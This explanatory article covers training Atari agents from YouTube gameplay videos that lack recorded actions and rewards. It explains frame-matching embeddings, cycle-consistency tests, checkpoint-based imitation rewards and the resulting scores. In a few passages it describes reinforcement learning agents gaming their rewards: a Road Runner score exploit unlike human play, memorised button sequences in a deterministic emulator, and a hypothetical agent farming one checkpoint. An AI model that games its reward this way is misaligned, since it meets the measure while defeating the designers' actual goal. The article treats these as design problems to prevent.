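# Learning to play Atari games from video without recorded actions

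## What does a gameplay video show, and what does it leave out?

Programs that learn to play video games mostly learn by trial and error. The program presses buttons, and a learning algorithm makes the presses that came before a gain in score more likely. This fails in some games because random pressing almost never scores. A person stuck on such a game would watch someone who can play it, and video sites hold plenty of footage, including games from the early 1980s for the Atari 2600 home console. Since 2018, researchers have trained game-playing programs on this footage. This is difficult because a video contains little besides pictures and sound. It does not record which buttons the player pressed, or the score in a form that a learning algorithm can use.

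### The Atari test bed

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented the software on which most of this work runs. It uses an emulator, a program that reproduces the Atari console on a modern computer, and lets another program, the agent, take the player's place. The emulator produces 60 frames for each second of play. The agent receives one frame at a time, as a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high with a palette of 128 colours. It then chooses one of 18 actions, which are the combinations of nine joystick positions (three on each of two axes) with the single button pressed or not. The environment reward is usually the change in the game score between frames. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game.

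Agents usually choose an action once every few frames, and the emulator repeats it until the next choice. This is called action repeat or frame skipping. Bellemare and colleagues repeated each action for five frames, which gives 12 decisions a second, and four frames is also common. Many agents receive the last four frames as a stack, because a single frame doesn't show which way anything is moving. They get no sound. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) trained agents from online videos that had soundtracks, but the agents' own environment had none.

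A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

The emulator can make a weak agent look strong because, in nearly all games, it starts in the same state every time and the same inputs always lead to the same outcome. A program can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested such a program, the Brute, which keeps a tree of the input histories it has tried and follows the best one so far. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for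 DQN (deep Q-network), a standard neural-network learner that uses the screen. They then switched on sticky actions, which make the emulator repeat the previous action instead of taking the new one with probability 0.25 at every time step. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

A program that worked out every button press behind an expert's recording could replay them in the deterministic emulator from the same starting state and score like the expert, without any ability to play. Many experimenters begin each episode with a random number of do-nothing steps, which is a weaker safeguard than sticky actions. Machado and colleagues object that the emulator stays deterministic after those steps and that methods like the Brute still do well.

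### Three games where random play finds almost nothing

In a hard exploration game, rewards are so rare that random play almost never reaches one. Three Atari games have become the usual examples.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves an explorer through the rooms of an Aztec pyramid. The first room is a single screen of platforms and ladders, with a key, locked doors and a skull that kills on contact. The player earns no points until they reach the key, which they must do without falling or touching the skull. They then have to carry the key back to a door to leave the room. As Aytar and colleagues point out, people guess at once that the skull is dangerous and the key opens something. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random doesn't have these guesses to guide it.

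Aytar and colleagues put the first reward at about 100 steps from the start. With 18 possible actions at each step, there are 18¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹²⁵, different input sequences of that length. (Their paper prints the figure with the base and exponent swapped, as 100¹⁸, which is only 10³⁶.) Bellemare and colleagues make the same calculation for one second of play without action repeat and get 18⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁵.

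The count overstates the odds against finding the key, because many different sequences reach it and few games distinguish all 18 actions at every moment. Even if only eight actions had distinct effects, there would be about 10⁹⁰ sequences, and each further step before the reward would multiply that number by eight. Without demonstrations, Aytar and colleagues' agent never collected a reward in Montezuma's Revenge.

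Pitfall! also penalizes exploration. The player has 20 minutes to find 32 treasures scattered over 255 jungle screens, and loses points by falling down holes or running into rolling logs. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that it may be the most difficult Atari game, because positive rewards are very sparse and negative ones dense. An agent that explores will lose points long before it finds treasure, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to avoid losing points. Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, has a published average score of exactly 0.0, which is consistent with this explanation.

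Private Eye, in which a detective gathers clues and recovers stolen goods, poses a further problem because some rewards are worth 10 points and others 25,000. The original DQN clipped every positive reward to 1, so, as Hester and colleagues observe, a large reward counted no more than a small one. They replaced each reward r with sign(r)·log(1 + |r|), which turns 10 into about 2.4 and 25,000 into about 10.1. This preserves the order of the rewards by size and keeps the numbers small enough for a network to handle.

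### What an ordinary demonstration records

An agent that cannot find the rewards on its own can learn from the play of a demonstrator, who may be a person or another program. This is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the problem as classification, training the agent to predict which action the demonstrator took on a given screen. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) write the objective as minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. They also describe the method's main weakness, which is that one wrong action can take the agent to a screen the demonstrator never visited. The agent has no training data for that screen, so its next action is likely to be worse.

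Hester and colleagues' method, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations or DQfD, combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and it shows how much a conventional demonstration has to contain. A person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times. The software logged the agent's view of the game, the action, the reward and the end of each episode, for between 5,574 and 75,472 steps per game. DQfD then trained a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Before the agent played at all, the network made 750,000 training updates on the demonstrations alone, and each update combined four losses:

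- A one-step loss compares Q(s, a) for the recorded action with the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.
- A ten-step loss does the same with ten recorded rewards in a row, which carries the value of a distant reward back to earlier screens faster.
- A supervised loss, max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a\*), pushes the network towards the demonstrator's action a\*. The margin l(a) is 0 for a\* and 0.8 for every other action, so the loss vanishes only when every other action is valued at least 0.8 lower.
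- A penalty on large network weights discourages overfitting.

With only the pictures and no log, the supervised loss cannot be computed because a\* is missing. The one-step and ten-step losses cannot be computed either, since both require the action to revalue and the reward that followed it. Only the penalty on the weights remains, and it does not depend on the demonstration.

With the log, DQfD averaged 4,739.6 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against a previous best of 3,705.5. It also reached a positive score in Pitfall!, which no earlier learner had done. Behavioural cloning on the same recordings did worse than the demonstrator in every game. Removing either the supervised or the ten-step loss lowered DQfD's scores in Montezuma's Revenge.

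A learned model can replace missing rewards more easily than missing actions. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a version of DQfD whose stored demonstrations contain no rewards, so a trained reward model computes them from the screen. The demonstrations still include the demonstrator's actions, which the supervised loss needs.

### What a YouTube video lacks

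| | Demonstration logged for DQfD | Gameplay video from YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | The view the agent itself will have | A recording from another setup |
| Actions | Logged at every step | Absent |
| Rewards | Logged at every step | Absent, except as score digits in the picture |
| End of episode | Logged | Visible at best |
| Sound | Not used | Usually present |

The difference in the picture row is easy to underrate because people barely notice it. Aytar and colleagues compare the first frame of Montezuma's Revenge from the Arcade Learning Environment with the first frame of a YouTube recording. Both show the same room, but they differ in size, resolution, aspect ratio and colour, and the YouTube frame has text and an avatar laid over it. In one of the recordings they used, the game fills a window 481 pixels wide and 342 high, while the emulator's frame is taller than it is wide.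 A systematic difference like this between the demonstration and what the agent sees is called a domain gap, and DQfD assumes there is none.

The videos also differ in timing. Aytar and colleagues list 13 videos, which they had to start at points between 0 and 25.6 seconds in. After that, the players go at their own pace and make their own choices, so the 500th frame of one video need not correspond to the 500th frame of another.

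Learning under these conditions is called imitation from observation. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) defines it as learning from a sequence of observations o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, instead of the state-action pairs used in ordinary imitation learning. The aim is still a policy that behaves like the demonstrator. The paper divides the problem into perception, which includes the domain gap, and control, which includes working out what to press. Unlike a person watching television, the agent can also try actions in the emulator and see what they do.

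Researchers have used that advantage in different ways. One is to reward the agent for matching the video. A neural network turns each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be compared with another frame's, and the agent earns an imitation reward whenever its own screen comes close enough to the next part of the video. The agent then learns which buttons to press through reinforcement learning. Aytar and colleagues took this approach, and their agents passed the average human score in all three games. Another approach is to infer the actions with an inverse dynamics model, which estimates which action leads from one frame to the next, and then apply behavioural cloning as if those actions had been recorded. A third is to train a model to predict what an expert's screen would show next, and to use the prediction as a reward or a plan.

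### Copying buttons, copying screens and pursuing a goal

"Behaving like the demonstrator" can mean several things, and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the demonstrator walks towards the skull, jumps over it and then collects the key.

An agent that copies actions presses jump at the same step as the demonstrator. If a sticky action delays the press by a few frames, the explorer may run into the skull, and the remaining presses are then useless. An agent that reproduces the sequence of states tries to reach the same screens in the same order, with the explorer first in front of the skull, then past it, then at the key. It can jump earlier or later as needed. But if someone moved the key to another platform, this agent would still head for the key's position in the video. Only an agent that pursues the demonstrator's goal would go to the new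 platform.

As long as the key stays in the same place, an agent of the second kind and an agent of the third can produce the same play and the same score. Analyzing the video more carefully does not remove the ambiguity, because, as Burnwal and colleagues note, many reward functions can explain the same optimal policy. The demonstrator may have wanted the key, the points, the door beyond, or a fast time. Torabi and colleagues similarly note that the rewards researchers design from demonstrations are estimates and may not be the ones the demonstrator was acting on.

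The game score does not settle what the goal was either. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what human players would consider the point of the game. Hester and colleagues report that in Road Runner, agents that learn from the score typically reach superhuman totals through an exploit that differs greatly from human play. Footage of ordinary players would steer an agent towards playing the game as people do, but the agent would score lower.

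## How can videos of the same game from different sources be matched?

To reward an agent for following a video, researchers need to tell whether the agent's screen and a video frame show the same point in the game. They can't match frames by comparing pixels, because the recordings differ in appearance, or by frame number, because players progress at different speeds.

The problem is easier when two cameras film the same event. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed actions such as pouring a drink with two smartphones at once. Two frames from the same instant must show the same stage of the action, however different they look. A network f learns an embedding that places such frames close together, by satisfying

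‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

Here a is a frame from one phone, p is the other phone's frame from the same instant, n is a frame from a different moment, and α is a fixed margin.

YouTube videos of Atari games don't come with matching frames already paired. In Montezuma's Revenge, one player may wait for the skull to roll past while another jumps over it straight away, and the two may then leave the first room by different doors. After that, one video can show rooms that never appear in the other, so speeding up or slowing down one of the videos wouldn't line them up.

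Aytar and colleagues therefore trained a network without matched pairs. They used self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself instead of from human labels, and each training example came from a single video. They expected that a single network trained on the same task in several recordings would learn to represent the game in the same way in all of them. For each game they took four YouTube videos lasting three to ten minutes, trained on three and kept the fourth for testing. The training data included no frames from the emulator.

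### Guessing how far apart two frames are

In the main task, temporal distance classification, the network receives two frames from one video and predicts which of six intervals separates them: 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 or 21–200 frames. Aytar and colleagues count 9,000 frames as ten minutes, which implies 15 frames a second, so the last interval runs from about 1.4 to 13.3 seconds.

The embedding network φ turns each frame into a list of 1,024 numbers, scaled so that the list has length 1 as a vector. Its input is a stack of four consecutive colour pictures. A second, smaller network τ multiplies the two embeddings element by element and outputs a probability for each interval. Both networks train on the cross-entropy loss

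L = −Σⱼ yⱼ log ŷⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 for the correct interval and 0 for the others, and ŷⱼ is the predicted probability.

Suppose the training program draws a video of Montezuma's Revenge, then the interval 5–20, then a distance of 12 within it, then frames 1,000 and 1,012. The correct answer is 5–20, the fifth of the six intervals. If the network gives that interval a probability of 0.6, the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. If it gives only 0.1, the loss is 2.30, which is worse than the 1.79 from giving all six intervals equal probability. The program then adjusts the weights of both networks to make the correct interval more likely. Aytar and colleagues did this for 200,000 steps with 32 pairs each, or 6.4 million pairs.

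To do well, φ has to represent the parts of the picture that change with time. Walls and ladders look the same in frames 1,000 and 1,012, so they are little help in estimating the time between the two frames. The positions of the explorer and the skull are more useful, because each can move only a short distance in 0.8 seconds. Over longer gaps, positions become less reliable, since the explorer may have walked away and come back. A lasting change, such as the key moving from its platform to the inventory at the edge of the screen, is then a better clue.

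The network can ignore differences between recordings because both frames of a pair always come from the same video. A player's logo or an odd colour balance appears in both frames, so it doesn't help to tell a gap of 2 frames from a gap of 20.

The task doesn't guarantee a good embedding, though. If the screen shows a running clock, the network could calculate the distance from it without learning how the game works. At distances of one to three frames, the two stacks share frames, so the network could identify short gaps partly by detecting the repeats. The loss also never compares one video with another, so a network that encoded each video differently could do just as well on the task, and only the shared weights make that less likely.

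### What the soundtrack adds

Aytar and colleagues added a second task, cross-modal temporal distance classification, in which the model predicts the time gap between a frame and a snippet of sound from the same video. A separate network ψ splits the sound into 256 frequency bands and turns it into an embedding. A classifier built like τ, but with its own weights, makes the prediction. The total loss is L = L_tdc + λL_cmc, where L_tdc is the loss on pairs of frames, L_cmc is the loss on frame-sound pairs, and λ sets the weight of the sound task.

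Atari games make sounds when the player jumps, picks something up or scores, so the soundtrack marks many important events. The key in Montezuma's Revenge covers only a small part of the screen, so comparing pixels would barely detect its disappearance. But φ can't match the pickup sound to the right moment unless it represents whether the key is still there. Different recordings also share these sound effects, even when their colours and picture sizes differ.

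The agent can benefit from the sound task even though its emulator is silent. During training, errors on that task change the weights of φ, which processes only pictures. After training, Aytar and colleagues discard ψ and both classifiers and use φ alone to compare the agent's screen with the video.

### Testing a match without knowing the right answer

Neither loss compares two videos, so the researchers needed a separate test of whether the embeddings lined up. Because they had no labels showing which frames corresponded, they used cycle-consistency, which checks whether a frame matched to one in another video is matched back to itself.

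The test starts from frame vᵢ of video V and finds wⱼ, the frame of video W with the closest embedding. It then finds vₖ, the frame of V whose embedding is closest to that of wⱼ. Frame vᵢ is cycle-consistent if i and k differ by at most 1, and the score is the percentage of frames in V that are cycle-consistent.

Suppose each embedding is a single number instead of 1,024:

| Frame number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
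|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video V | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Video W | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Frame 2 of V, at 1.0, is closest to frame 3 of W, at 0.8. The frame of V closest to 0.8 is frame 2, so frame 2 passes. Frame 5 of V, at 4.0, is closest to frame 5 of W, at 2.2, but the frame of V closest to 2.2 is frame 3. Frame 5 fails because frame 3 is two frames away and the tolerance is one frame. Frame 4 also leads back to frame 3 but passes because it is only one frame away. Frames 1 and 3 lead back to themselves, so four of the five frames pass and the score is 80%.

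A frame can fail this check even when the embedding is good. Frame 5 might show a room that the second player never entered, in which case W contains no correct match for it. A frame can also pass when its match is wrong. If an embedding matched the first frame of V with the last frame of W, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, every frame would return to itself and the score would be 100%.

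Many frames can also pass the two-way test by chance. If all the distances between n frames of V and n frames of W were independent random numbers, the frame closest to vᵢ would have vᵢ as its own closest frame with probability n/(2n − 1), or about one half. Real distances are not independent, so 50% is not a strict baseline, but a two-way score of 40% is still weak evidence by itself.

The three-way test is much harder to pass by luck. It adds a third video U, and vᵢ must return both by the route V→W→U→V and by the route V→U→W→V. If distances were random, a single route would end within one frame of its start with probability about 3/n, or 0.3% for videos of 1,000 frames.

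### How well the videos matched

Aytar and colleagues ran the two-way test between the held-out video and the first training video, and added the second training video for the three-way test. For comparison, they tested plain pixel distance and two earlier methods, which they tuned for the best three-way score. One was the single-view version of Sermanet and colleagues' network, which needs only one camera and learns similar representations for frames close in time and different ones for frames further apart. The other was L³-Net, which learns whether a picture and a sound come from the same moment but doesn't distinguish between longer and shorter time gaps.

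| Way of comparing frames | Two-way score (%) | Three-way score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 30.5 | 8.4 |
| Single-view time-contrastive network | 32.2 | 15.9 |
| Temporal distance classification | 42.0 | 23.0 |
| L³-Net | 27.3 | 10.9 |
| Cross-modal classification | 41.7 | 23.6 |
| Both classification tasks combined | 44.2 | 27.5 |

The three-way test separates the methods more clearly, with the combined embedding scoring more than three times as high as pixel distance, compared with less than one and a half times as high in the two-way test. L³-Net does worse than pixel distance in one test and better in the other. The 0.6-point difference between temporal and cross-modal classification is too small to rank them, but both clearly beat the earlier methods, and combining them improves the scores further.

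Even with the best embedding, 55.8% of frames fail the two-way test and 72.5% fail the three-way test. Some of them probably have no counterpart in the other video. Others may fail because the tolerance is only one frame, a fifteenth of a second. When a player stands and waits, consecutive frames look almost the same, so a frame can return to a point five frames away and fail even though the match is good enough in practice. The remaining failures are real mistakes, but the score can't be used to count them because it does not separate these causes.

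This embedding can't translate one video into another frame by frame, but the imitation reward requires less. It compares the agent's screen only with the next checkpoint or two, without searching the whole video for the closest match. An embedding that confuses two distant parts of the game can therefore still work, as long as it distinguishes the next checkpoint from the screens just before it.

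The scores also compare YouTube videos only with one another. They don't measure how well a video matches the emulator, which is what the agent needs. To check that match, Aytar and colleagues recorded a path through the first room of Montezuma's Revenge in the emulator and plotted it with the same path from three YouTube videos, one of which they hadn't used to train the network. They reduced 1,024 dimensions to two with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. The four paths lie close to each other when plotted from the combined embedding, but not when plotted from raw pixels.

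Plots of the other embeddings suggest why the combination works best. With sound alone, the paths break into scattered pieces, probably because important sounds are rare. The single-view time-contrastive network turns the walk to the key and back into one smooth curve, although the two halves should partly resemble each other because the explorer passes the same places twice. It seems to have learned the passage of time better than the state of the game. However, these plots cover only one room, and t-SNE can distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than a score measured between the emulator and the videos would have been.

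### What the network responds to

Aytar and colleagues also mapped where on the screen individual units of φ were most active. They could do this because φ's early layers are convolutional, so each unit responds to a small region of the picture. In the last convolutional layer, they found units that responded to the player, to enemies and to the inventory, but saw no such response to the moving sand in the background or to features peculiar to one recording. When they added up the activity of all units, the networks trained with sound responded more strongly to the key and to its place in the inventory.

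This agrees with what the two tasks should reward, but it doesn't establish that the embedding depends on those objects. The researchers chose which individual units to show, and two more layers process the activity before it becomes an embedding. A map also shows where a unit responds, but not how that response affects the embedding. A more direct test would be to erase the key from a frame and measure how far the embedding moves.

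Another experiment tested more directly what the embedding contains. Aytar and colleagues froze φ and gave the agent φ's output in place of the screen. The agent learned somewhat less well than when it trained its own visual layers, but it still outperformed earlier methods in Montezuma's Revenge. The embedding must therefore retain much of what a player needs to see. The researchers caution that it may miss some elements of the screen, because the network trained without interacting with the game.

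### What changed in later embeddings

Single-view time-contrastive networks and temporal distance classification both learn from the order of frames within one video. Sermanet and colleagues treated frames within 0.2 seconds of each other as similar and frames more than 0.4 seconds apart as different. Aytar and colleagues preferred classification because it does not require tuning these ranges or the margin α, although they still had to choose the boundaries of their six intervals.

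A year later, some of the same researchers found a way to train on the match between videos directly. Cycle-consistency had served Aytar and colleagues only for choosing between finished networks. Picking the single closest frame is an all-or-nothing step, so it doesn't indicate how a small change in the network's weights would improve the match. Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, replaced the closest frame with a weighted average of all frames in the other video. For a frame with embedding uᵢ, the average is

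ṽ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, with αⱼ proportional to exp(−‖uᵢ − vⱼ‖²)

so nearby frames count most. They then weight the frames of the first video by their closeness to ṽ in the same way. The weighted mean of their frame numbers, μ, is the place where the trip ends, and σ² is the variance around it. The loss is (i − μ)²/σ² + λ log σ, which is small when the trip ends close to frame i and the weights are concentrated there.

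Dwibedi and colleagues tested this on videos of people pouring liquids and doing sports. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the order of matched frames agreed. It is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for reversed order, so it detects the backwards matches that cycle-consistency allows. With networks trained from scratch, their method scored 0.75 on the pouring videos and 0.60 on the sports videos, compared with 0.66 and 0.50 for the time-contrastive network. They did not test temporal distance classification or any games. They warn that Kendall's tau assumes no frame repeats, which is a poor assumption for a game in which the player keeps returning to the same rooms.

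Matching frames one at a time can put them in an impossible order. *Representation Learning via Global Temporal Alignment and Cycle-Consistency* (2021) describes a loss that also accounts for the order of matches across the whole video. *Learning by Aligning Videos in Time* (2021) minimises a loss for aligning two whole videos. That loss alone allows trivial solutions, so the method also keeps frames that are close in time close in the embedding, and pushes distant frames apart.

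*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) used temporal cycle-consistency to teach simulated agents from videos of agents with different bodies. The embedding reflected progress through the task, so the agent being trained didn't have to follow any particular video. *XIRL* averaged the embeddings of the videos' last frames to get a goal g, and rewarded the agent with −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ, where φ(s) is the embedding of the agent's current view and κ is a scaling constant.

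The method would be hard to apply to Montezuma's Revenge because it assumes that every video shows the same task completed successfully. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) addresses the case where some videos show failures. Aytar and colleagues list scores from 6,100 to 242,900 points for their videos of Montezuma's Revenge. Players with such different scores probably stopped in different places, so the average of their last frames might not correspond to any place in the game.

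### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods often start from a visual network already trained on a large collection of images, and focus more on the order and timing of frames. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, use such a network without further training. They show that even accurate matches between frames can produce a bad reward if the method doesn't handle order properly. Optimal transport, a common way to match two sets of frames with the smallest total distance between them, can give an agent that visits every stage in reverse the same reward as one that visits them in the right order. Dynamic time warping preserves order by stretching one sequence to fit the other, but an agent can stall at an intermediate stage until almost the end and still receive a high reward.

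Their own method, ORCA, estimates how likely it is that the agent has passed through all the frames of the demonstration in order. If Pₜ,ⱼ measures how closely the agent's view at time t matches frame j, then the coverage up to that frame is

Cₜ,ⱼ = max(Cₜ₋₁,ⱼ , Cₜ,ⱼ₋₁Pₜ,ⱼ)

The agent covers frame j either by keeping the coverage it already had or by matching frame j after covering the earlier frames. On simulated robot tasks with badly timed demonstrations, this method had an average return of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method, on a scale where 1 is the expert's return. A game video would be far longer than these demonstrations. With 9,000 frames and a match of 0.99 on each, the product of the matches would fall below 10⁻³⁹, so the method would need widely spaced frames.

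*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents the recent method most similar to temporal distance classification. It also predicts the time between two frames of one video by choosing among intervals with a cross-entropy loss, but its distances have a sign. For frames u and v in a video of T frames, the target is (v − u)/(T − 1), which is negative if v came first. The network of Aytar and colleagues can't tell which frame came first, because multiplying two embeddings element by element gives the same result in either order. The sign lets the prediction serve directly as a reward, which is positive when the agent's next view looks later in the task and negative when it looks earlier.

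Liu and colleagues trained on 100 videos for each of ten simulated robot tasks. Their agents, which also received a signal when they completed a task, reached an almost perfect success rate on nine of the tasks within 200,000 steps. When the researchers removed the negative distances, performance dropped sharply on two tasks where the robot often fails to grasp an object.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the network can fail when the same picture appears at different stages of a task. If a robot's hand passes the same point on its way out and on its way back, with four steps left the first time and one the second, the same picture has two correct answers and the network predicts about 2.5. The explorer in Montezuma's Revenge makes a similar trip to fetch the key. The inventory shows whether he already has it, but the embedding must represent the inventory to separate the two visits.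 Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network a longer history of frames when the picture alone is ambiguous.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Huey and colleagues tested their methods on video games. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) matched emulator screens with YouTube footage of 1990s games, but without a learned embedding. To measure how far language models that can process images got in a game, they took frames of milestones, such as the ends of levels, from walkthrough videos. They compared these frames with the agent's screen using a perceptual hash, which reduces each picture to a short string of bits so that similar pictures get similar strings. The program counts a milestone as reached if the two hashes differ in fewer than 12 bits.

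This works because many milestones, such as the screen after a particular opponent is defeated, look nearly the same however the player got there. The method is less suited to following a player from moment to moment. Zhang and colleagues report that it works poorly when two situations differ in only a small part of the screen, and that health bars and different aspect ratios require manual tuning. For *Kirby's Dream Land*, they had to lower the threshold to between 6 and 8 bits.

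## How was one YouTube video turned into a reward, and how well did the agents play?

Aytar and colleagues used the embedding to build a reward from the one video per game that they had kept out of the network's training. They marked points along the video and gave a reinforcement learning agent a small reward whenever its screen matched the next point.

### A reward about once a second

The marked points, called checkpoints, are every 16th frame of the video, as embedded by the network φ. A ten-minute video has 9,000 frames, so neighbouring checkpoints are about 1.07 seconds apart. It has 562 checkpoints, and a three-minute video has 168.

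The imitation reward for matching a checkpoint is

r = 0.5 if φ̄(agent's screen) · φ̄(checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The bar means that the program subtracts an average embedding from each embedding and then rescales the result to length 1. The subtraction matters because all the screens of a game have a lot in common. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a normalised dot product of 0.98, almost a perfect match, although they have opposite signs in the second number, the only one that varies. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a normalised dot product of −1.

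For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts any pair within 60 degrees of each other. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude, so they would almost never reach 0.5 by chance. But the vectors for screens from one game don't point in random directions, so some false matches are still likely.

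At 0.5 per checkpoint, an agent that follows a ten-minute video from beginning to end earns a total reward of 281. The spacing of the rewards matters more than the total. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) breaks the trip to the first key into five stages: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over the skull and up a third ladder. An agent without guidance must complete all five before it earns any reward, so the five probabilities multiply. If each stage succeeded one time in ten, the agent would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts. With rewards along each stage, it could learn the first ladder after about ten attempts and then practise the rope.

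(Salimans and Chen put the true rate for random play at about one reward in half a million steps. That is rare, but far less hopeless than a count of all possible input sequences suggests.)

### Why the checkpoints have an order

One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Aytar and colleagues pointed out that if the agent could collect any checkpoint at any time, it might stay in the same few situations and gather the same reward repeatedly. An agent that repeats each action for four emulator frames makes 15 decisions a second, so it would earn 450 by standing on one checkpoint for a minute, compared with 281 for following the whole video. Discounting increases the advantage of standing still: with γ = 0.99, standing still forever is worth 50, while collecting a new checkpoint every 16 steps is worth about 3.4.

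Aytar and colleagues therefore made the agent collect the checkpoints in what they call soft order. After checkpoint n, only n + 1 and n + 2 can earn a reward. Here is an invented stretch of play in which the agent has just collected checkpoint 40:

| Moment | Checkpoints on offer | Dot products | Reward | Last collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 and 42 | 0.62 and 0.35 | 0.5 | 41 |
| B | 42 and 43 | 0.44 and 0.30 | 0 | 41 |
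| C | 42 and 43 | 0.47 and 0.56 | 0.5 | 43 |
| D | 44 and 45 | 0.38 and 0.21 | 0 | 43 |

At moment C the agent skips checkpoint 42. Perhaps it jumped a little earlier than the player in the video, so its screen never quite matched. It can't go back, so the most it can earn from the video drops from 281 to 280.5. An agent that skipped every second checkpoint would still get to the end, with about half the reward.

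The agent can miss one checkpoint but not two in a row. If it matched neither 42 nor 43, even a perfect match with 44 would earn no reward, and nor would any later checkpoint until the agent went back and matched 42 or 43. This can happen when the agent leaves a room by a different door from the player's, so the rule keeps the agent fairly close to the player's route.

Timing is much less constrained. No checkpoint has a deadline, and the agent has a reason to hurry only because later rewards are discounted. It can therefore wait for the skull to pass even if the player didn't. If the player did wait, several neighbouring checkpoints will look nearly the same, so the agent can probably collect them in quick succession and move on.

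### Training the agent

Aytar and colleagues trained the agents with IMPALA, a distributed reinforcement learning method in which many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a central program that updates the policy. They ran 100 copies. They trained one version of the agent on the imitation reward alone and another on the sum of the imitation reward and the environment reward.

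The agent uses IMPALA's network with one change. Besides the screen, the policy receives two numbers that measure how close the agent's current view is to each of the next two checkpoints. The screen alone doesn't show which part of the trail comes next, and these numbers provide a hint by rising as the agent approaches. Because the network takes them as inputs, the trained agent still needs φ and the embedded video when it plays.

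Aytar and colleagues also tried restarting the agent from checkpoints it had already reached, so that it could practise late sections without replaying the whole game. They expected this to help with such long demonstrations, but it brought minimal improvement.

### The scores

This table shows the average game scores of the best agents, along with the earlier results Aytar and colleagues chose for comparison. Ape-X is a version of DQN that collects experience from many copies of the game in parallel.

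| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,743.0 | 6,464.0 | 69,571.0 |
| Rainbow, no demonstrations | 384.0 | 0.0 | 4,234.0 |
| Ape-X, no demonstrations | 2,500.0 | −0.6 | 49.8 |
| DQfD, logged demonstrations | 4,659.7 | 57.3 | 42,457.2 |
| YouTube agent, imitation reward only | 35,926.1 | 53,407.6 | 98,212.5 |
| YouTube agent, both rewards | 41,098.4 | 60,258.9 | 98,763.2 |

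(The DQfD figure for Montezuma's Revenge is slightly below the 4,739.6 in Hester and colleagues' own paper. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

The agents in the second-to-last row never received a reward for points, yet they scored between seven and nine times the human average in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, and 1.4 times the average in Private Eye. They picked up treasure because doing so was part of matching the video. Adding the environment reward raised the scores by 14%, 13% and 0.6%, respectively. Each figure comes from a single best policy, so the gains may be partly luck.

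The agents also did well against learners that had more information. In Montezuma's Revenge, the YouTube agent beat Ape-X DQfD, a larger successor to DQfD that, unlike the YouTube agent, learned from the demonstrator's actions. Salimans and Chen list Ape-X DQfD's score as 29,384.

Aytar and colleagues also trained agents with the same checkpoints but compared raw pixels instead of embeddings. This worked best with the threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.92. Even then, the pixel-guided agent reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye but made no progress in the other two games. So the checkpoints are of little use without a good way to recognise them. The learning curves don't include an agent trained with only one of the two embedding tasks, so they don't show whether the soundtrack, which improved video matching, also improved play.

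The second set had no imitation reward. IMPALA alone found no rewards in Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall! and only the first two in Private Eye. This baseline probably makes Montezuma's Revenge look harder than it is. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on nearly two billion frames without demonstrations or an exploration bonus, and it averaged 2,497 points. They note that several earlier groups reliably reached about 2,500. That makes 2,500 points a fairer baseline than zero, but it is still far below 35,926, so the conclusion holds.

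### What "human-level" means here

Aytar and colleagues write that their agents "convincingly exceed human-level performance". Human-level here means the average human score in the table, which for Montezuma's Revenge is 4,743 points, far below what better players score.

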